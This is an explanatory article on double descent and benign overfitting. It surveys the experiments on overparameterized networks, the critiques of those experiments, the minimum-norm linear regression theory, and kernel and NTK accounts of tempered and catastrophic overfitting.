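# Double descent and benign overfitting as explanations of why overparameterized networks generalize

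## What is double descent, and what did the first experiments show?

In double descent, a machine-learning model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model grows, sometimes to below its earlier minimum. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit its training data exactly. Benign overfitting is a related phenomenon, in which a model fits its training data exactly, including the noise, with almost no harm to its predictions. Since about 2019, researchers have used both ideas to explain why very large neural networks predict well even though they have more than enough parameters (adjustable numbers) to memorize their training examples.

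Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the training error, its error on a fixed set of examples. What matters in use is the test error, the error on fresh examples from the same source, and a network generalizes well when that is low. Classical statistics relates test error to model size through the bias-variance trade-off. Suppose that each label equals a true value plus random noise of variance σ². The expected squared error of a prediction then splits into three parts:

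$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \sigma^2$$

Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance is the scatter of the predictions around that average from one training set to the next, and σ² is noise that no predictor can remove. A straight line fitted to points from a cubic curve has high bias because it misses the bends whatever the sample. A polynomial with as many coefficients as points has high variance because it passes through every point, so its shape changes greatly when the noise changes. In the textbook account, adding parameters lowers bias and raises variance, so test error follows a U-shaped curve and the best model size is at its lowest point.

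The three-part split always holds mathematically, but the trade-off between bias and variance is only an expectation, and it can fail in very simple settings. In *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, Curth (2024) simulated predictors that average the labels of the k nearest training points, where a larger k means a simpler predictor. With 100 training points, bias and variance on new inputs both fell as k rose from 1 to about 10.

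### Networks that fit random labels

Neural networks are much harder to reconcile with the textbook account. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the training labels of standard image classifiers with random ones, keeping the architecture, size and optimizer settings the same. They trained a small Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, it reached 100 percent training accuracy and up to 89 percent test accuracy. With random labels, it again reached 100 percent training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78 percent, about chance level. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network still fit 95.2 percent of the training labels.

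This matters because classical guarantees of generalization depend on limits to what a model can fit. Rademacher complexity, for instance, measures how well a class of functions can match random labels, which is close to what the random-label experiment tested. A class that matches them perfectly has the maximum complexity, and the guarantee then places no useful limit on test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the networks' effective class of functions were simple, training error on random labels would have been high, but it was not.

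To test the obvious explanation for why the networks generalized, Zhang and colleagues turned off regularization, meaning any technique that discourages complicated fits. Without random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the small Inception network still scored 85.75 percent on the test set, compared with 89.05 percent with both. Regularization helped, but the network kept most of its ability to generalize without it. Regularization could also hinder memorization, since AlexNet, another standard image network, failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

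The team also trained networks on mixtures of true and random labels. The networks fitted every mixture perfectly, and test error rose steadily towards chance as the share of wrong labels grew. Evidently they were learning whatever signal remained while memorizing the rest. A network of this size can fit the training data in many ways, most of them presumably useless on new images, yet training finds a useful one. The puzzle is therefore about inductive bias, a learning procedure's preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well.

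### The 2019 curve

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed a single curve that contains the classical U and continues past it, and they gave double descent its name. Their cleanest case uses random Fourier features, a model equivalent to a two-layer network with a frozen first layer. Each of its N features is a wave with a randomly drawn direction and frequency, and fitting adjusts only the coefficients that combine the waves:

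$$h(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\, e^{i\langle v_k, x\rangle}$$

The training set held n = 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Least squares has a single solution when the number of features N is below n, but above n infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. Belkin and colleagues chose the shortest of these vectors, called the minimum-norm interpolator. Test error followed a U-shaped curve for small N and peaked at N = n, where the model could not classify digits at all. Past the peak, it fell below the lowest point of the U. The limiting model with infinitely many features did better than every finite one.

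Their explanation is based on the norm of the coefficients. At the threshold, the model has just enough freedom to fit every point, so features that barely relate to the data need large coefficients. Beyond the threshold, more functions fit the data, including smoother ones with smaller norms, and the minimum-norm rule picks those. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, 40 random features gave an exact fit with a (scaled) norm of about 695, while 4,000 features gave a norm of about 159 and a visibly smoother curve. Belkin and colleagues call this preference for smoother functions a form of Occam's razor. Researchers dispute whether deep networks behave similarly.

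For labels without noise they also proved a bound. If the true function h* belongs to the limiting kernel's function space and d is the number of input dimensions, any interpolating function h in that space satisfies, with high probability,

$$\sup_x |h(x)-h^*(x)| < A\,e^{-B(n/\log n)^{1/d}}\left(\|h^*\|+\|h\|\right)$$

The theorem shows that a smaller norm gives a smaller bound, but it is of little use for estimating the error on real images. With d = 784 pixels and n = 10,000 examples, (n/log n)^(1/d) barely exceeds 1, so more data hardly tightens the bound.

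The same shape appears in a simple polynomial-fitting problem. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) sampled the function tanh(10x) at 51 evenly spaced points and fitted polynomials of rising degree. The error fell at first, then grew to more than ten million at degree 50, where the polynomial has exactly as many coefficients as there are points. It dropped again at higher degrees, where many polynomials fit the points exactly and the software selected one of them. The data contain no noise, so a mismatch between the function and the polynomials is enough to produce the peak. The fit never became good, however, and more targeted methods easily beat it.

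Belkin and colleagues also looked for the curve in neural networks and random forests. For a fully connected network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, they expected the threshold near n × K parameters, where K is the number of outputs. With ten digit classes, that is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, and the peak appeared there. The same formula gives around a billion parameters for ImageNet. That is roughly the number needed to drive squared error to zero, but a network can memorize labels with fewer. Zhang and colleagues had already fitted most of the random labels they gave ImageNet images with a far smaller network. For random forests, which average many decision trees, Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree grow more leaves until it fitted 10,000 digits, then added more fully grown trees. They again saw two descents.

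Statisticians had not drawn this curve earlier, Belkin and colleagues suggest, because classical work used small fixed sets of features, or rich models that were almost always regularized, which flattens the peak. Random Fourier features save computation only when there are far fewer features than training examples, so few people had reason to use more features than examples. With neural networks, the peak occupies a narrow range of sizes, and practitioners usually stop training before reaching it. Curth adds that much of classical statistics measured error at the training inputs, with freshly drawn labels. An interpolating model returns the old noisy label at each of those inputs, so its error is σ² from the old noise plus σ² from the new, or 2σ², however many parameters it has, which makes a second descent impossible on that measure.

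Some researchers had seen double descent before 2019. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the curve to a 1989 experiment by Vallet and colleagues, who used minimum-norm linear regression on artificial data. They varied the number of examples rather than the number of features, but the ratio of the two is what matters. Opper and colleagues derived the peak theoretically in 1990, and Duin plotted very similar curves on real data in 2000. Loog and colleagues still credit the 2019 paper with going well beyond this earlier work, above all in its experiments with the neural network and the forests.

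### Was the peak an artifact?

The neural-network result was also the easiest to challenge. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected that its clear peak depended on an unusual training scheme. Belkin and colleagues started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of the next smaller one, but started networks above it from random weights, as is usual. Shah estimated from the plots that test accuracy at the threshold was about 80 percent with reused weights and about 85 percent without. He thought the bump that remained without reuse could be noise.

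The paper's appendix supports much of this. Belkin and colleagues write there that they reused weights because small networks are sensitive to their starting point, and reuse makes training error fall steadily with size. When every network started from random weights, the results varied much more and training error no longer fell steadily, though they judged the double descent "still clearly discernible". Other training settings also changed at the same boundary. Smaller networks had a decaying step size and could stop as soon as they classified every training example correctly, while larger ones kept a fixed step size for 6,000 epochs (passes through the data). Because several things changed just where the curve turns, this experiment alone is weak evidence about neural networks.

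Shah made a similar complaint about the forests and the Fourier features. Averaging trees and choosing the smallest norm both begin only at the threshold, and either would be expected to help. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) tested this experimentally. When they began averaging trees before the single tree had reached full size, the peak moved and could even disappear. For the Fourier features, they showed that the minimum-norm fit is equivalent to fitting n coefficients on a basis of n directions extracted from all N features. Past the threshold, extra features therefore improve the basis without adding coefficients to fit. By varying the basis and the number of fitted coefficients separately, they could shift the peak or create several. When they plotted test error against a measure of effective parameters on new inputs, the curves became U-shaped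 again.

This criticism weakens the forest results more than the Fourier feature results, because the experimenters chose when to start adding trees. In the linear model, the change in behaviour comes from the learning procedure itself, since gradient descent started from zero finds the unique least-squares solution below the threshold and the minimum-norm one above it. Curth and colleagues left deep networks as an open question.

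### Deep networks, training time and more data

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) changed Shah's mind with the experiments in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained ResNet18s, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 after giving 15 percent of the training images a wrong label. This label noise makes the effect easier to see. They varied the width of the layers from very narrow to the usual 64 channels and trained every network the same way, from random weights, for 4,000 epochs. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak around the width at which the network could just fit its training set, and fell again. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, showed a peak on German-to-English and English-to-French translation with no added noise.

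Parameter counts alone could not say where these peaks would fall, since adding label noise or data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) moved them towards larger models. So Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error, on average:

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T) = \max\{\,n : \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))] \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

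Here D is the source of the data, S a sample of n examples from it, and ε a small tolerance. The measure covers the whole procedure, so longer training raises it and harder labels lower it. Their hypothesis distinguishes three regimes:

- If effective complexity is sufficiently smaller than the sample size, any change that raises it lowers test error.
- If effective complexity is sufficiently larger than the sample size, any change that raises it also lowers test error.
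- If the two are about equal, a change that raises it may help or hurt.

Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis is imprecise. They set ε at 0.1 by rule of thumb, have no formal definition of "sufficiently", and do not know what determines the width of the critical zone. A defender could therefore explain away almost any contrary result by assigning it to that zone after the fact. Allerbo and Schön (2026) note in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* that the hypothesis's complexity measure is often impossible to calculate, especially for overparameterized models, which have more parameters than an exact fit needs. The hypothesis does make one testable prediction, that whatever moves the interpolation threshold also moves the peak, and this held across the experiments.

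It also led them to look for peaks along other axes. A large network starts training with low effective complexity and gains more with every epoch, so a single training run can cross the threshold. In the runs with label noise, test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting its training set, and fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. For a medium-sized network that could barely fit the data by the end of training, test error followed a U-shaped curve over time, and stopping early would have given the lowest test error. Networks too small ever to fit the data kept improving throughout training.

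Adding training data can move a model back across the threshold, because fitting more examples exactly takes a bigger model. The extra data lowers the test error curve as a whole but also shifts its peak toward larger models. For some Transformer sizes, the shift outweighed the overall improvement, and training on 18,000 sentence pairs instead of 4,000 gave worse translations on test data. For image networks near the threshold, the two effects roughly cancelled, and quadrupling the data did not improve test performance.

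Nakkiran and colleagues offer what they call an intuition for why the peak exists. At the threshold, effectively only one setting of the model fits the data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions everywhere. A bigger model has many exact fits, and training somehow finds one that fits the wrong labels without damaging the other predictions. Theory supports this explanation for linear regression. One of their experiments suggests that variance contributes to the peak in deep networks too, because a vote among five networks, each trained with its own random draw of wrong labels, helped most near the threshold. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) reports that averaging predictions over eight training chains also shrank the peak, but it still describes the cause as not well understood in full generality.

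### What shrinks the peak, and when it appears during training

Label noise makes a large difference, and it affects the two kinds of peak differently. These are results from Nakkiran and colleagues:

| Network and task | Added label noise | Peak over model size | Peak over training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | none | no, a plateau | no |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
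| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | none | yes | no |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| Transformer, translation | none | yes | no |

(CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten.) A peak over model size can thus appear on clean data, although OpenAI, where one of the paper's authors worked, calls it smaller and easy to miss there. Every peak over training time in the paper's summary of results came with added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues doubt that noise is fundamental and see it as a stand-in for any mismatch between the data and what the model can naturally express. This view is consistent with Trefethen's noiseless polynomials.

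Early stopping, which ends training when error on held-out data stops improving, usually removes the peak because training ends before the network fits the training data exactly. They found one exception, a ResNet18 on clean CIFAR-100, where the peak over model size remained even with the best possible stopping time. They never saw more data hurt performance under optimal stopping. Weight decay reduces effective complexity, and in a preliminary experiment, varying its strength on one fixed network also produced double descent. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that we should no longer expect the peak with the regularization practitioners normally use, and suggest that this is a reason published scaling studies of language models generally lack one.

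Later work has narrowed down when the epoch-wise peak occurs. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30 percent wrong labels and tracked correct and wrong labels separately. The largest network learned only the correctly labelled images for about 100 epochs. It then began to memorize the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000, then fell. The two smaller networks eventually fit the wrong labels about as well as the largest one did but never had a second descent, so memorizing the noise is evidently not enough to produce one. The largest network was both deeper and bigger than the others, so the experiment doesn't show whether depth or size made the difference.

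Double descent also appears in particle physics data whose labels were not deliberately corrupted. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, Vigl and Heinrich (2025) trained Transformers to estimate the momentum of 40,000 simulated particle jets and found peaks over both model size and training time. They then trained networks to sort simulated collisions into four classes. The peak over training time appeared when the classes had their natural, very unequal frequencies, but not when the classes were balanced. Vigl and Heinrich suspect that imbalance makes the network learn some features much later than others. However, the unbalanced set held 7 million events and the balanced one 800,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance.

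Shah doubted that the intuition about a single exact fit, which works for model size and sample size, also works for training time. There it seems to require a network to memorize the noise badly and then, with no new data, memorize it again in a better way. Differing speeds of learning would also resolve this doubt, because if the network learns some useful features late, it doesn't need to memorize the noise a second time.

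Vigl and Heinrich also found that in the jet task, the second descent never got below the minimum that smaller models or shorter training had already reached. But in a 15-class version of the sorting task, the largest networks, with up to a billion parameters, clearly beat the small ones when each network was selected at its best epoch. Early stopping removed the peak entirely with 3,000 training events, but a peak remained with 150,000 events and a deeper network.

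## How can a linear model fit noise exactly and still predict well?

Linear regression is simple enough for mathematicians to work out when an exact fit to noisy data does harm and when it doesn't. The model predicts a label as a weighted sum x·θ of p features. Write the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and their labels as a vector y. If p is larger than n, the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector for which Xθ = y, is

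$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

Gradient descent from zero ends at this solution because each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights are always such a combination. Every other exact fit equals this one plus a vector at right angles to all the training inputs, which makes the weights longer without changing any training prediction. For a single training example with features (1, 1) and label 2, the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both fit, but gradient descent from zero can only move along the direction (1, 1), so it stops at (1, 1), the shorter solution. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) extends the argument to any loss that reaches zero at exactly one prediction for each label, so training to zero on absolute error gives the same weights as on squared error.

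### Where the peak comes from

The peak is easiest to calculate when all p features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 and the label is x·θ plus noise of variance σ². The excess risk, meaning the expected test error minus that of the best possible predictor, is then the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Putting y = Xθ + ε into the formula splits the learned weights into a signal part and a noise part:

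$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}X\theta + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\varepsilon$$

The signal part is the projection of θ onto the n directions that the training inputs span. Those directions are random, so on average the projection keeps a fraction n/p of the squared length of θ and loses the rest. The noise part is the shortest exact fit to the noise alone. Its expected squared length is σ² times the expected trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, which for a Gaussian matrix is n/(p−n−1). Below the threshold, least squares loses no signal, and the matching calculation gives p/(n−p−1). Altogether:

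$$\text{excess risk} = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & p < n-1 \\[2ex] \|\theta\|^2\left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right) + \sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n-1} & p > n+1 \end{cases}$$

Many papers call the whole signal term the bias. Strictly, only ‖θ‖²(1−n/p)² of it is bias, and the remainder is variance due to the random choice of inputs. With 100 examples, σ² = 1 and ‖θ‖² = 1, the formulas give:

| Features p | Error from noise | Signal lost | Excess risk |
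|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021) note in their survey *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* that the variance is infinite at p = n−1 and p = n+1.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains the blow-up by considering the effect of adding one example. When n is just below p, a new input lies almost entirely in the span of the earlier ones, with only a small component outside it. The earlier examples have already fixed the weights within that span, so the model can fit the noise in the new label only by changing the weights a lot in the direction of that small component. When p is far larger than n, the component outside the span is large, and a small change in the weights is enough. The same mechanism makes extra data harmful near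 the threshold. With 1,000 features, ‖θ‖² = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives an excess risk of about 0.19 at 900 examples and 1.1 at 990.

An exact fit produces a peak in test error only when the calculation has to invert a nearly singular matrix in this way. Dar and colleagues describe a method for finding low-dimensional structure in data that can interpolate without this inversion, and its test error has no peak at the threshold.

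The last row of the table shows that test error can descend a second time without the model becoming useful. At 1,000 features the noise adds little error, but the model has also lost nine-tenths of the signal, and its excess risk of 1.01 is slightly worse than the 1.00 it would get by always predicting zero. When σ² equals ‖θ‖², the noise term n/(p−n−1) is always larger than the fraction n/p of the signal that the model recovers, so no model beyond the threshold beats predicting zero, however many features it has.

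In practice, added features usually bring new information, and they differ in variance. Dar and colleagues simulated both effects with 32 examples and up to 128 features. Features the model leaves out act as extra noise in the labels, so adding them reduces that noise. When most of the signal lay in high-variance features, test error fell steadily beyond the threshold and the best model was overparameterized. When they moved most of the signal to lower-variance features, test error still had a second descent, but the best model was below the threshold.

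### Hiding the noise in weak directions

Benign overfitting requires more than a second descent, because the model must fit noisy labels exactly while its excess risk tends to zero as the data grow. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the minimum-norm interpolator achieves this. They assume that the average label is a linear function of the inputs, and that the noise has at least some fixed variance and no heavy tails. They also assume that the inputs, once rotated to their principal directions and rescaled, have independent components without heavy tails. Under these assumptions, whether overfitting is benign depends mainly on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the input covariance, which are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions.

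Two effective ranks describe the directions left over after removing the k strongest. Each counts directions, but gives less credit when the variance is unevenly spread:

$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}$$

If m equal eigenvalues remain, both ranks equal m. In general R_k is at least as large as r_k. The smaller rank sets the boundary between strong and weak directions: k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant above 1 that the theorem leaves unspecified. If k* is at least a certain fraction of n, or if no k qualifies, the expected excess risk stays above a constant fraction of σ². Otherwise the noise contributes, up to constant factors,

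$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

The k*/n term is the ordinary price of estimating k* weights from n noisy examples. The other term comes from the weak directions. If there are enough of them, the weak parts of any two inputs are nearly at right angles, and all the weak parts have about the same squared length Λ, the sum of the weak eigenvalues. The matrix XXᵀ is then approximately X_S X_Sᵀ + ΛI, where X_S holds the strong features only, and the strong weights become

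$$\hat\theta_S \approx X_S^\top\left(X_S X_S^\top + \Lambda I\right)^{-1} y$$

This is the formula for ridge regression with a penalty of strength Λ on the squared length of the weights. Ridge regression gives up an exact fit by adding that penalty. Here, the weak directions have the same effect on the strong weights without an explicit penalty. They also fit whatever the strong weights leave unexplained, including the noise, so the full model still fits every label. A new input is nearly at right angles to the weak parts of all the training inputs, so the noise fitted there hardly affects its prediction. Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025) write in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* that the signal "is not learned in the tail at all", so benign overfitting also requires that the labels depend very little on the weak directions.

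Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1 and a million directions of variance 0.00001. The weak variances add up to Λ = 10. For k below 10, r_k is at most 20, and at k = 10 it jumps to a million, so k* = 10. R₁₀ is also a million, so the noise term is 10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.011, up to constants. The strong weights are multiplied by 1,000/(1,000 + 10), which shrinks them by about 1 percent.

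We can check the 0.001 from the weak directions by hand. To fit an error of size e in one label, the model adds e/10 times the weak part of that input to its weights. The inner product of the weak parts of two independent inputs has variance Σλᵢ² = 0.0001, so each example adds about (σ²/100) × 0.0001 to the expected squared error on a new input. A thousand examples add about 0.001σ².

If the same total variance of 10 is spread over only 2,000 weak directions, with 0.005 in each, the implied ridge penalty and the 1 percent shrinkage are unchanged, but R₁₀ falls to 2,000 and n/R₁₀ is 0.5. The isotropic formula, applied to the weak directions alone, puts the harm at 1,000/999, or about 1, which shows roughly how loose the constants are. With twice as many weak directions as examples, the model can therefore fit the noise exactly, but the noise still harms its predictions. The value k* = 10 holds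 only if b is at most 2. For a larger b, no k qualifies, and by the theorem the harm is at least a constant fraction of σ².

### How special do the data have to be?

The eigenvalues have to meet two demands that pull against each other. They must fall slowly, so that many weak directions remain, yet their sum must be small compared with n, or the implied penalty would wipe out the signal. Bartlett and colleagues show that in a fixed infinite-dimensional space hardly any data satisfy both. For eigenvalues of the form

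$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{k^{\alpha}\,\ln^{\beta}(k+1)}$$

overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. Eigenvalues of 1/k² fall too fast. In that case r_k is roughly k, so it doesn't reach bn until k is about bn, and by then every direction the data could pin down counts as strong. Eigenvalues of 1/k fall too slowly, because their sum is infinite. Even inside the permitted range the benefit can arrive very slowly. With α = 1 and β = 2, the noise term shrinks roughly as 1/ln n, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves it.

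Overfitting is benign under much broader conditions in finite dimensions, provided the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples. In the second part of the theorem, Bartlett and colleagues start with eigenvalues that decay exponentially and add a small constant ε to the eigenvalue in each of p directions, as if a little uniform noise had been added to the inputs. Overfitting is then benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total added variance εp is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. If εp were exponentially small, the original eigenvalues would exceed ε in a number of directions proportional to n, and k*/n would not vanish. Bartlett and colleagues regard this finite case as typical and the infinite-dimensional case as unusual.

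### When the true relation is not linear

All of this assumes that the average label really is a linear function of the features. Shamir dropped that assumption and found that suitable eigenvalues are no longer enough. He considered inputs with a fixed number of strong coordinates x_S, distributed in any way, and a very large number of weak coordinates x_W that are nearly at right angles from one example to the next. As the dimension and the sample grow, the strong weights of the minimum-norm interpolator approach the solution of a weighted regression:

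$$\hat\theta_S \to \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(y - x_S^\top v)^2}{\|x_W\|^2}\right]$$

The weighting arises because an input with a short weak part needs large weak weights to absorb a given error, so the shortest overall solution fits that example through the strong weights instead. The weighting makes no difference if the true relation is linear, because the true weights are best under any weighting. If the relation is curved, the best straight line depends on the weighting, and the interpolator generally ends up with the wrong one.

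In his example, a single strong feature x₁ is uniform between −a and a, the label is exp(x₁), and the squared length of the weak part is also about exp(x₁). The best linear predictor has a positive slope in x₁, about 1.10 when a = 1. The interpolator's slope tends to zero, so its predictions stop depending on the only useful feature, however much data it is trained on, even though the covariance of the inputs is a textbook case for benign overfitting.

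This result depends on a link between the input and the length of its weak part. If the weak coordinates are independent Gaussian noise, as in Shamir's simplest setting, the lengths are nearly equal, the weights cancel, and the interpolator finds the best linear predictor even for a curved relation. Likewise, the omitted features in the simulations by Dar and colleagues did no comparable damage because they were independent of the features the model used. Shamir argues that truly linear relations are the exception in practice, which seems right, but his theorem doesn't establish how often real data also have weak parts of the harmful kind, which has to be determined empirically.

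His other objection applies even when the true relation is linear. Training to zero squared error gives the same weights as training to zero absolute error, but the best predictor is the mean label for squared error and the median for absolute error. If the noise is skewed, the mean and median differ, so the interpolator can't be the best predictor for both. In his example it converges to the mean, so the overfitting is benign for squared error but not for absolute error. A similar argument shows that overfitting is not benign in general for a single neuron with a nonlinear output, even when the data come from exactly that kind of neuron.

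### Why classification is more forgiving

A classifier with two classes only has to get the sign of x·w right, so errors in the size of the prediction often cost nothing. Gradient descent on the usual classification losses converges in direction to the max-margin predictor, the shortest w for which y(x·w) ≥ 1 on every training example, with labels y of +1 or −1. With the same kind of inputs as before, Shamir proved that the strong weights of this predictor asymptotically minimize

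$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(0,\;1 - y\,x_S^\top v)^2}{\|x_W\|^2}\right]$$

The weighting by length remains, but the loss still pushes predictions towards the correct sign. For almost any bounded data that a linear rule can separate with a margin, he shows that overfitting is benign if the share of randomly flipped labels is low enough. How low depends on the data, and for some symmetric arrangements, such as certain pairs of symmetric clusters, any share below one half works. He also constructs a case in which minimizing this loss gives a poor classifier. The proofs require very high dimensions. In his Gaussian example, the dimension must grow faster than the cube of the number of examples, which is a billion for 1,000 examples. He did not try to find the weakest sufficient condition.

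Tsigler and colleagues studied the minimum-norm interpolator and ridge regression as classifiers for two clusters with centres at μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. Accuracy depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\mu^\top w}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

which compares the separation of the clusters along w with their spread in that direction. For Gaussian clusters, a ratio of 3 means an error rate of about 0.13 percent on correctly labelled data. One of their results has no parallel in regression, where the interpolator learns nothing from the weak directions. Even if μ lies entirely in the weak directions, the classifier can be as accurate as one likes, because every training input contains a copy of μ or −μ and the copies add up.

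Flipping a small constant share of the labels can change the learned weights drastically. When μ is large, the part of the solution that matches the noise-free one can point the wrong way about half the time. The lower bound on the ratio still changes little, because most of the extra terms cancel. For very large μ, the bound is high under exactly the conditions that make the regression noise term, k*/n + n/R_k*, small. Classification thus relaxes the requirement of a linear relation, but the guarantee still needs many weak directions to spread the noise across. With flipped labels, Tsigler and colleagues proved only this lower bound, so a classifier might still do well on data that fail the conditions.

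## Do the linear and kernel results describe deep networks as they are trained?

The main argument for applying the linear results to neural networks concerns very wide ones. A network's output f(x; w) is a nonlinear function of its weights w, but close to the starting weights w₀ it is nearly linear in them:

$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The wider the network, the less each weight has to move to fit the training data. Under a standard scaling of the weights, the approximation becomes exact as the width tends to infinity. Training then amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of features, one for each weight, and gradient descent finds the exact fit that changes the weights least. Only the inner products of these features matter to the result:

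$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot\nabla_w f(x';w_0)$$

This similarity function is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Kernel regression is linear regression on the features that such a function defines, and there may be infinitely many of them.

Bartlett and colleagues point out that the NTK comes close to meeting their conditions for benign overfitting. The number of features is finite but very large, and under reasonable assumptions about the data, the eigenvalues can decay slowly. Their theorem still doesn't apply, because it requires the features to vary independently once rotated to their principal directions. If the inputs have ten dimensions, for example, ten numbers determine all of the network's millions of features, so the features can't all vary independently. Bartlett and colleagues also call the NTK setting "somewhat unrealistic" and leave the extension to deep networks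 as an important open problem.

The NTK limit is unrealistic partly because the weights barely move. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe it as a "lazy" regime in which a network's features hardly change. Ordinary networks change their internal representations during training, a process called feature learning. In the NTK limit, the data and the starting weights fix the eigenvalues that determine whether overfitting is benign, but training can change those eigenvalues in an ordinary network.

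Nakkiran and colleagues also found the peak near the interpolation threshold in ordinary deep networks, which is another reason to expect the linear results to apply to them. But we can infer little from the peak about how much the noise harms models far beyond the threshold.

### Between benign and catastrophic

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argue that deep networks trained to interpolation are neither benign nor useless. They classify learning procedures by what happens to the expected test error as the number of examples n grows without limit and the task stays the same:

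| Overfitting | Regression: excess risk tends to | Classification into K classes: error rate tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | zero | the lowest possible rate |
| Tempered | a finite value above zero | a rate between the lowest possible and guessing |
| Catastrophic | infinity | the rate of random guessing, 1 − 1/K |

The nearest-neighbour rule is a simple tempered method. It gives each new input the label of the closest training example, including that label's noise, so in regression its excess risk tends to the noise variance σ² as the training set grows.

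Training error is zero in all three categories, so it can't distinguish them. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) proves that every interpolating classifier stores the same number of bits of label noise. Classifiers differ in how much of that noise affects their predictions on new inputs. On an artificial task with 4,096 examples, about 15 percent of them mislabelled, the error rate was 12.5 percentage points above the lowest possible for the nearest-neighbour rule and 0.5 points above it for a random forest.

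For kernel regression without a penalty, Mallinar and colleagues could calculate the category from the kernel's eigenvalues λᵢ. As n grows, the error from the true function vanishes and the expected test error approaches

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}, \qquad L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad \text{with } \kappa \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i L_i = n$$

Each Lᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how fully the model learns direction i. If the model learned n directions fully and ignored the rest, the sum of squares would equal n and the error would be infinite. If it learned a huge number of directions slightly, the sum of squares would be small compared with n, and the noise would add little error. The same mechanism hides noise in weak directions in linear regression.

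When the eigenvalues follow a power law, λᵢ = i^(−α) with α above 1, the sum of squares is (1 − 1/α)n. The test error then tends to ασ², so the excess risk is (α − 1)σ² and the overfitting is tempered. If the eigenvalues decay much faster, the overfitting becomes catastrophic.

The category of overfitting therefore depends on the kernel. The Gaussian kernel, which measures similarity by the squared distance between inputs, has eigenvalues that fall faster than any power law, and its overfitting is catastrophic. The Laplace kernel uses the plain distance. If the data lie on a d-dimensional surface, its eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent α = 1 + 1/d, which gives an excess risk of roughly σ²/d, where σ² is the noise variance. For inputs on a sphere, the NTK of fully connected networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z), has the same decay. By this calculation, an infinitely wide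 ReLU network would have an excess risk of about 10 percent of the noise variance in ten dimensions and 1 percent in a hundred. Other types of unit can give kernels with catastrophic overfitting.

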